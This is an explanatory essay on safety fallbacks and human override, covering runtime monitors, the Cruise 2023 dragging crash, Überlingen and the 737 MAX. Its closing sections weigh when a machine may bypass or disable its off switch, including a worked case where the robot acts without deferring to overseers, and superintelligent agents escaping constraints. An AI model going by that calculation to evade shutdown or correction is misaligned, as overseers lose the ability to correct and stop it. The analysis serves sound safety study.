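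Earlier alerts give people more time, but they are wrong more often because the system has to act on weaker evidence. People who hear many false alarms learn to ignore them. Uber's one-second delay was an attempt to avoid false alarms, and it used up most of the time that was left. After the crash, the company removed the delay and reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

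That lower speed was a useful countermeasure. A car at 25 mph takes 1.8 times as long to reach an obstacle as a car at 45 mph, and needs less than a third of the distance to brake. Designers can rarely make people respond that much faster, but they can limit the speed at which the system may operate when it relies on a human to take over.

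## Fallbacks that work without a human

When nobody can take over in time, a system has to handle its own failure. The guidelines give switching to rule-based operation as an example, but they don't specify when that is good enough.

In May 2016, an automatic fallback saved a student pilot who had passed out at the controls of an F-16 over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At the third call, the F-16's collision-avoidance system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

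The pilot was unconscious, and the instructor saw the danger but couldn't reach the controls. The fallback worked partly because it had to detect only one danger, hitting the ground, and had a manoeuvre that nearly always helps. Most fallbacks for AI systems have to cover more kinds of failure, and the right response is less obvious.

### When stopping is safe

The simplest fallback is to stop. A factory robot can usually stop moving, and a program that reads scans can return no result. Engineers call a system fail-safe if stopping leaves it in a safe state, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault, often with reduced function.

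An aeroplane has to be fail-operational because it needs to keep moving to stay in the air. Hobbs and colleagues note that cars and aircraft that can land vertically may come to rest somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a safe circle. A ventilator also has to keep working, because a patient who can't breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes if it stops. If its adaptive software fails, it should keep delivering breaths at a fixed rate that a doctor has set.

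Many safe states are safe only for a while. The circling aircraft will run out of fuel, and an insulin pump's fixed background rate may suit a sleeping wearer but not one who gets up and eats breakfast. A car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger from the traffic behind it almost immediately. A designer therefore has to know how long each state stays safe and what will happen before that time runs out.

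A fallback that keeps the system running also needs more working equipment than one that stops it. The ventilator needs power, a pump and at least one reliable pressure sensor, and the fallback won't help if the original fault has disabled any of them.

### A monitor with a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the machine, but only while a simpler backup controller could still take over safely. The backup does less, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine within stated limits. A monitor switches between the two. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about twenty years earlier. Simplex belongs to a wider family of methods called runtime assurance, which check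 and correct a controller while it operates.

The monitor's inputs are the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, and sometimes the command that the learned controller proposes. It has to switch before the machine reaches a state from which the backup can't recover. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and is 40 metres from a wall. It can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2 × 5 × 40

which gives a maximum speed of 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. At 25 m/s, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that break no safety limit from the smaller set of states in which the backup can keep the machine within its limits.

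The monitor also needs a margin because it checks the state only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s travels two metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at least 42 metres from the wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of setting this margin, which multiplies the fastest rate at which the machine's state can change by the time between checks.

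An insulin pump could use the same design. The backup would stop the pump, but it couldn't remove insulin already delivered, which keeps acting for hours. A wearer with normal glucose at midnight could already have too much insulin in his body for stopping the pump to prevent a dangerous low at 2 a.m. The monitor would therefore have to track both current glucose and the insulin still acting, and block any dose that would make recovery impossible.

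Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's response from the current state at each check. Advance calculation leaves less work for the monitor but becomes impractical for complicated machines. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with one another, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

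Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to two machines controlled by neural networks, a pendulum that has to stay balanced and a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated the region from which the backup could restore balance. They had no complete equations for the dangers the rover might meet, so its monitor enforced limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The backup prevented failures that the neural networks would otherwise have caused. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching between controllers can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to return control to the neural network only when the machine is well inside its limits.

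A major advantage of Simplex is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network, and can update it without repeating the safety proof. But the proof applies only if the rest of the design works:

- The monitor may receive a wrong state. If the glucose sensor reads too high, the monitor will approve a dose that is too large.
- The engineers' model of the machine may be wrong, for instance because the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s².
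- The monitor may enforce an incomplete limit. *Certified Control* (2021) makes trust in a monitor depend on whether its check is sufficient for safety and whether engineers have isolated it properly from the rest of the system.
- The monitor or backup may itself fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller.

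Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, but they still want some confidence in the main controller. This is sensible because a controller that constantly pushes the machine towards its limits gives the monitor more chances to fail.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

A system can also decline to act on an output that is likely to be wrong. The model gives each output a confidence score, and if the score is below a threshold, the system withholds the output (abstention) or passes the case to a person or another program (deferral). Abstention is enough for a program that suggests diagnoses, since a doctor can make the diagnosis without it. A moving car can't abstain from steering, so it needs another controller to take over.

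In the earlier example of selective review, the improved insulin pump flagged 1,000 of its 10,000 doses as uncertain, including 70 of its 100 errors. No nurse is there to check them at night, so suppose the pump delivers the background rate whenever it flags a dose. If that rate is wrong for 20 of the flagged doses, total errors fall from 100 to 50. The fallback reduces errors as long as it is wrong for fewer than 70 flagged doses.

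The pump's confidence was above the threshold for the remaining 30 errors. The manufacturer could raise the threshold to catch more of them, but the pump would then use the background rate more often and the wearer would lose much of the benefit of automatic dosing. Uncertain cases also tend to cluster. A fever may make every dose uncertain for two days, so a fallback that is acceptable for one dose may be poor treatment for the whole illness.

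Abstention depends heavily on the confidence score. Developers can check whether outputs with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, but only on data they have. A neural network can give a wrong output with high confidence when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Nesti and colleagues note that an attacker can also make tiny changes to an input that produce a wrong output with very high confidence. A system that abstains only when the model's score falls below a threshold would not abstain in either case.

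Some systems check whether an input resembles their training data, as the safety cage in the SMIRK braking system did. Such a check can accept a dangerous input that closely resembles that data, and it can reject a harmless one, such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

Recent research treats unfamiliar inputs as one reason to take control away from a learned system. Nesti and colleagues propose combining checks for unfamiliar inputs with estimates of the model's uncertainty and defences against attackers, but they left testing these to future work. Their experiments therefore don't show how often such checks would catch a dangerous input. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a learned controller should keep control only while a runtime monitor can justify it, partly because the controller may meet situations that its developers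 did not foresee. This is a good principle, but the monitor's designers face the same difficulty, because the monitor must recognise situations they did not foresee.

### The minimal risk manoeuvre

Developers of automated cars call their fallback a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), the car starts this manoeuvre when the system can no longer drive or the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car then tries to reach the safest state possible in the situation, using whatever sensors, maps and vehicle data still work.

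Cao and colleagues warn that the car may lack information it needs for the manoeuvre, because it starts the manoeuvre after something has gone wrong. For example, a car that has lost its side cameras may have to change lanes to reach the hard shoulder. They recommend comparing the information each manoeuvre needs with what would be available after each fault, and duplicating equipment where information would be missing. Their code, which came out of an EU-funded project with 13 carmakers, consists of questions for developers and does not prescribe technical solutions.

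The right manoeuvre depends on what the car can still do. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, used five degraded states:

| State | What the car can still do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Work normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Return to base under stricter driving limits |
| 3 | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
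| 5 | Stop quickly in its lane |

Pulling over requires more driving ability than stopping in the lane, even though it looks safer. A car that overestimates its remaining ability may therefore choose a more dangerous manoeuvre. The term "minimal risk condition" can also mislead. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it means only a stable stop at the end of the manoeuvre, intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and is not necessarily the least risky option.

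### The hazard that remains

A simple formula shows how much protection a fallback provides. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures, c the share that the system detects, and q the chance that the fallback then fails. Hazards remain when the system misses a failure, or detects it but fails to deal with it, so the residual rate is:

λ[(1 − c) + c·q]

Suppose an insulin pump has a dangerous failure once every 10,000 hours, or 0.0001 times per hour. It detects 99% of these failures, and its fallback fails once in 1,000 attempts. The rate of unhandled failures is then 0.0001 × (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 1.1 per million hours. Ten thousand pumps running all year would have about 96 unhandled failures, compared with 8,760 if they had no fallback.

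The table shows how the rate changes with c and q.

| Case | c | q | Residual hazards per million hours | Share from undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pump | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 91% |
| More reliable fallback | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 99% |
| Better detection | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Shared causes | 0.99 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 9% |
| Shared causes, better detection | 0.999 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 1% |

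Making the original pump's fallback ten times more reliable hardly helps, because nearly all of the remaining hazards come from failures the pump never detects. Making detection ten times better removes about four-fifths of those hazards.

This changes when one cause disables both the main system and the fallback, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a weak battery might shut down both the dosing program and the controller that should replace it. If about one detected failure in ten also disables the fallback, q rises to roughly 0.1 and the residual rate rises about tenfold. Better detection then helps very little, because the pump can detect the failure but has no working fallback to switch to.

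Designers can reduce shared causes of failure by giving the fallback its own sensors, power supply and software. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the backup on a single chip to save space and power, using software to isolate them. The isolation should stop a crash or cyberattack in one part from spreading to the other, but it can't protect either part if the chip loses power. Shared sensors can also reduce c, since a monitor that reads the same faulty sensor as the controller may miss the fault.

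The value of c is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of failures, a tester needs to try about 300 varied failures and have the system detect them all. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation uses a threshold of one in a billion flight hours for "extremely improbable" failures. With the pump's λ, reaching that rate would require the system to miss fewer than one failure in 100,000, even if the fallback always worked. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 300,000 failures, all detected.

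### The cost of false triggers

A fallback can also cause harm by activating when nothing is wrong. If false triggers happen at rate f, and each causes harm with probability r, they add f·r to the residual rate. Suppose an automated car with the same residual rate of 1.1 per million hours makes an unnecessary emergency stop every 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops causes an injury. This adds 1 per million hours and nearly doubles the total.

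The manufacturer could raise c to 0.999 by making the monitor more sensitive, which would cut the hazards from real failures to 0.2 per million hours. But if false triggers became five times as common, they would cause 5 hazards per million hours, and the total would rise from 2.1 to 5.2.

In 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 automated driving systems because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). Braking is meant to prevent collisions, but it can cause one in that situation.

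False triggers can also lead people to turn the system off. A wearer whose pump reverts to the background rate every night may turn off automatic dosing, which removes both the learned controller and its monitor.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road while performing its fallback manoeuvre. Cruise later published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel about its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent about the technical causes. The times below come mainly from Exponent and are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

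| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian, who is crossing against the signal |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
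| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts it into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The robotaxi was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but to pull over after a side impact. The collision software located the impact using object-tracking data from just before it. But the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the tracking placed her at the side of the car. Exponent identified this error as the root cause of the second movement.

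A second error contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it kept looking for a place to stop.

The robotaxi detected the collision, so the failure was in its fallback. It was a common-cause failure, because the fallback relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A check on its wheels, which did not depend on recognising her, stopped the car. Koopman notes that without this check the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

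Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The hazard was that the car's design could not handle a person in that position, so a manufacturer that counted only broken parts and programming faults in λ would have missed it.

Exponent and Koopman differ in emphasis on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, almost exactly when she landed in its lane, and concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable. Koopman argues that the car could have stopped in time by responding immediately, and that it should have recognised the danger when the Nissan hit her a few feet away. Koopman seems right that a safer design would have slowed down earlier, but by Exponent's figures, the car had almost no time to spare once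 she was in its lane. They agree about what happened next. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Exponent's commissioned report relied on information from Cruise, and its public version has many redactions. Koopman recommends assuming that both this report and the one commissioned from Quinn Emanuel present Cruise as favourably as possible. Quinn Emanuel nevertheless found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October, and that Cruise did not point it out to regulators. It concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that employees intended to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

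In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles when the crash occurred. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was about 5% to 39%. The crash doesn't disprove the estimate, but it makes a rate as low as one per 100 million miles less plausible.

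The remedy was a software update that would have kept the robotaxi stationary. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, explained that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Staying still also has drawbacks, because the car may block an ambulance or other traffic. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets encouraged the company to make them move, and argues that waiting briefly for remote assistance would have been safer.

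### How much a fallback can replace

A fallback can replace a person in making a rapid response when designers can define the danger using things the system measures reliably and a simple action keeps the system safe. The F-16 met both conditions. In such cases, requiring a person to approve the response would usually make the system more dangerous.

The case for replacing people is much weaker when the system has to interpret an unusual situation. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early and that a driver could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash shows that a driver may not keep watching the road for hours, but deciding whether to move after a collision is a different task. The impact gets the driver's attention, and most people would want to know what they had hit.

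Designers can often combine an automatic fallback with human oversight by using the fallback to gain time. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. If it had stayed still until someone looked at the video, the automatic stop would have dealt with the immediate danger and a person could have made the harder decision about what to do next. This works only while it is safe to stay stopped and someone is available to respond.

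People also have to decide several things before the system goes into use. *Handling change during operation*, University of York guidance for AI in healthcare, recommends defining soft limits that warn of an approaching handover and hard limits that the system must never exceed. It also calls for deciding what the system does while a handover is pending, how long that can last, what it does after giving up control and when it may start again. For the insulin pump, a doctor and the manufacturer would have to decide how low glucose may fall before dosing stops, how many hours the background rate remains acceptable, and whether the program can restart itself at 4 a.m. or has to wait until the wearer is awake.

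## Who has the final say when human and machine disagree

An override protects people against a faulty machine, but the person who uses it may be mistaken, acting under threat or trying to do harm. If an insulin pump blocks a large dose, the wearer may be accounting for a meal that isn't in the program's data, or low glucose may have left him too confused to realise that the dose could kill him. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system, but it doesn't address cases in which the override itself would cause harm.

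Aviation has faced both problems. After a 2002 collision, investigators wanted pilots to follow an automated system's instructions over a human controller's. A regulator later made a manufacturer limit how far an automated system could counteract its pilots, following two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. TCAS first warns the crew about traffic. If the danger remains, it issues an advisory to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out themselves. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate, so one advises a climb and the other a descent.

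The aircraft were both at 36,000 feet, on crossing paths. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau, gives this sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend. TCAS advises it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
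| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

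The controller gave his instruction too late to ensure the required separation, but it might still have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. Instead, one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, so both descended and collided.

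TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, so the controller depended on the crews to report them. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* suggests this may have led the pilot in command to believe there was a third aircraft that TCAS was not displaying.

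The Tupolev's crew also had some reason to put the controller first, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. US rules already put TCAS ahead of the controller, but according to Albright (2012), a pilot who writes about flight safety, the international rules did not address conflicts between the two. The authorities had a warning in January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in almost identical circumstances (Albright, 2012).

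Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller tells them, unless complying is too dangerous. In 2004 it added that they should never manoeuvre against an advisory. This priority is now standard practice. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's reasoning that the design of TCAS allows only one response to an advisory, which is to follow it. A crew that acts on its own judgement instead defeats the coordination between aircraft, even if its decision would have been reasonable for an aircraft on its own.

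A clear rule doesn't guarantee that crews will follow it. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 km) horizontally of each other. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to a crew that first followed its advisory and then obeyed the controller, according to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights an automated system responding to faulty sensor data pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

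According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier models, mounted further forward, which made its controls feel lighter in some manoeuvres than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two (FAA, 2020).

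A pilot could counter MCAS with a switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset the software, and if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. MCAS did not account for how far the stabiliser had already moved, so its commands could add up until pilots who had overridden it many times could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

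The pilots also had a more lasting override, a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a different crew used these switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could work out what was wrong and deal with it. After the first crash, it ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure but did not ground the aircraft, and the second crash happened a little over four months later.

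Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. But the Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air pilots took longer and didn't understand the malfunction, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They listed nine contributing factors, not just MCAS, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The Ethiopian investigators focused on MCAS alone. Flightradar24 reports that the US and French investigation authorities then took the very unusual step of publishing separate comments.

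Before the 737 MAX could fly again, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew performs an emergency procedure. Boeing made several changes:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots' use of the switch no longer resets it.
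- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column alone.
- A separate monitor detects and shuts down wrong stabiliser commands from the flight computers.

The FAA set this condition for one aircraft type, but it would suit many other systems. An overseer doesn't have the final say in practice if she has to repeat an override every few seconds or find the right switch in an emergency she doesn't understand.

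The two cases seem to point in opposite directions because the machines had very different information. TCAS tracked the other aircraft directly and coordinated both manoeuvres, while the controller's information was out of date. MCAS relied on a single reading, which the pilots could compare with other instruments. A designer therefore needs to know what the human and the machine can each observe, and what happens if they act against each other, before deciding which should have the final say. The answer can also change within one system. It may be right for an insulin pump to override a confused wearer at night, but not after its sensor has started to drift.

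### Taking control and returning it

With TCAS, the pilot keeps control of the aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona, takes control for a few seconds and then returns it to the pilot.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the pilot can override it.

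The designers ranked three requirements. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not put the aircraft into a dangerous manoeuvre. The second is to avoid interfering with the pilot, who may be flying very low on purpose. Preventing collisions, the system's purpose, comes third. This order makes sense because false triggers lead people to switch a system off, but it means the designers accepted some crashes that an earlier intervention would have prevented.

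In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. This is a strong result, but it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system and so have an interest in its success, but its saves are fairly easy to count because the pilot would have hit the ground seconds later.

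Auto GCAS avoids most of the conflict over authority because it acts only when the pilot has almost no time left, and a conscious pilot almost never wants to hit the ground. Because pilots can override it, the system cannot stop one who intends to crash. Removing the override would protect against that pilot, but other pilots could then no longer overrule the system when its map or position reading was wrong.

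### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the same choice in a theoretical setting simple enough for exact comparisons. A robot is considering an action but is unsure of the action's value to a human, U. It can bypass the human and act, switch itself off, or defer, which means letting the human decide whether the action goes ahead.

Acting is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always decides correctly, the person allows good actions and stops bad ones, which are then worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U,0)], which is never less than either alternative. This gives a robot that is uncertain about U and has the same goals as the human a reason to leave its off switch alone.

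Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

(1 − ε)E[max(U,0)] + ε·E[min(U,0)]

The second term is the harm from bad actions that the person allows. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 5 = 4. Deferring is worth 9(1 − ε) − 5ε, or 9 − 14ε. This is more than 4 as long as ε is below 5/14, about 36%, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

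If the bad outcome has a probability of only 0.01, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.4ε, so deferring is now better only if the person is wrong less than about 5% of the time. The table shows other cases, including one where the robot would do better to switch itself off than to act.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Value of acting | Value of switching off | Value of deferring if ε is 10% | Deferring is best if ε is below |
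|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −8 | 0 | 4.8 | 32% |
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 7.6 | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 0 | 8.9 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.5% |

This is the harm-weighted review inequality from the discussion of human review, with the same error rate for good and bad actions. Here, though, the machine makes the comparison itself and uses the result to decide whether anyone may stop it.

The risk of a malicious overseer weakens the case for deferring. Suppose honest overseers are wrong 4% of the time, so the robot with a 1% chance of a bad outcome should defer. If an intruder has taken over the controls in 1% of cases and always makes the worse choice, the overall error rate rises to almost 5%, just above the limit of 4.8%. The robot should then act without deferring to anyone, including the honest overseers. In the game, an intruder can only allow or block what the robot proposes, which limits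 the damage he can do. An intruder who could order an insulin pump to deliver any dose would be far more dangerous.

*The Off-Switch Game* used specific formulas for the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that these are typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. The result is more general, but designers would still have to estimate those statistics for the people who will control the off switch.

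*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the machine each have incomplete information. Missing information can lead a sensible person to the wrong choice. The controller at Überlingen would probably not have repeated his instruction if he had known that TCAS was telling the Boeing to descend. Showing him the advisories could have reduced his ε without making him more skilful, and the BFU recommended developing a way to transmit them to the ground.

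### The case for corrigibility

In the off-switch game, the robot does not disable its off switch as long as it calculates that leaving the switch working is the better choice. Researchers who work on corrigibility, the design of systems that accept correction, object that this calculation may itself be wrong.

Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance of a bad outcome, and its overseer is wrong 20% of the time. By that estimate, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 7.8, so the robot acts. If the true chance is 10%, acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 6.2. If the true chance is 50%, acting is worth −20 and deferring is worth −1. The more the robot underestimates a given danger, the more confident it is in ignoring people.

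MCAS had a crude version of this problem. The FAA notes that the aircraft's computers could label a reading as valid even when the sensor was bent or miscalibrated. Software that checked its data to decide whether to obey the pilots would have detected no fault. Allowing a margin for its own errors would help only if the machine estimated that margin correctly, which is the same problem again. According to the corrigibility argument, a machine should therefore accept correction however reliable it estimates itself to be.

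If the robot's estimate of 1% is right, always deferring to this overseer loses about 1.6 per decision. If the robot might be mistaking 50% for 1%, always deferring is better on average if the estimate is wrong at least 8% of the time. If it might be mistaking 10% for 1%, the estimate would have to be wrong about 42% of the time. The case for unconditional correction is therefore strongest where a machine could be disastrously wrong and a needless stop does little harm. The designer has to judge this in advance, using evidence from outside the machine.

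*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) summarises an influential definition by Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, has no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown, ensures that any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its intended goal. The paper claims to prove that an agent can meet these conditions in one round of a partially observable off-switch game. It also gives an upper limit on the probability of violations over longer periods when the agent has learned its values imperfectly. This limit depends on the size of the learning and planning errors, which engineers would still have to measure.

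*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to do what a human wants, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. It proposes a method for making any goal corrigible, so that an agent would accept correction even if it had been given the wrong goal. Thornley proposes making agents compare only outcomes that last equally long, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that this can reduce performance and does not ensure corrigibility.

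### Objections to unconditional correction

A machine that accepts every correction will also accept corrections from people with no authority to give them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes combining corrigibility with safeguards against misuse as an unsolved problem. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which argues that corrigibility should be an AI system's only aim, acknowledges that this approach needs careful governance to prevent misuse. A password can help establish who is giving an order, but not whether that person is acting under threat.

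Knowing who each person is doesn't settle who has the final say, even when everyone is honest. A hospital, a doctor and a patient may all have a claim to control the same pump. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes that deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a governance question, so engineers can't solve it alone.

The right response to a stop command also depends on the situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. It also drops the usual requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since a machine that realises it is about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to turn it off. This seems right, but if the machine judges whether those circumstances apply, its acceptance of correction again depends on its own judgement.

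Human authority is harder to secure over very capable systems. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligent agent would be corrigible only if it accepted constraints that it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued them, but then designers would already have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Engineers might instead make the constraints impossible to circumvent, but nobody has demonstrated this at that level of capability. The paper also leaves open that such an agent might reason its way to accepting correction because human trust is useful to it, though that possibility would be a poor basis for approving a high-stakes system such as a medical device.

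Most of these objections are weaker for the systems used in hospitals and cars, which can't redesign themselves or plan to evade an operator. A switch that physically disconnects an insulin pump's motor, for example, stops the pump regardless of its software's objectives. But a mistaken or malicious person can still give a harmful instruction, and a more obedient system is more likely to carry it out.

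### Dividing authority

The simplest way to avoid giving either side complete control is to limit what each can do. The revised MCAS can still push the nose down, but only by an amount the pilots can counter. An insulin pump could limit its wearer in a similar way, letting him refuse or reduce any dose but increase one only up to a fixed maximum. The limit would protect against typing errors as well as intruders. It would sometimes block a wearer who needed more insulin, so he would need another way to get it, such as an injection.

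A two-person rule is another way to restrict dangerous overrides. Suppose two clinicians must both approve any dose above the maximum, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous dose 2% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 0.04% of the time. Their mistakes won't be independent if they read the same faulty sensor, or if the junior clinician signs whatever the senior one has signed.

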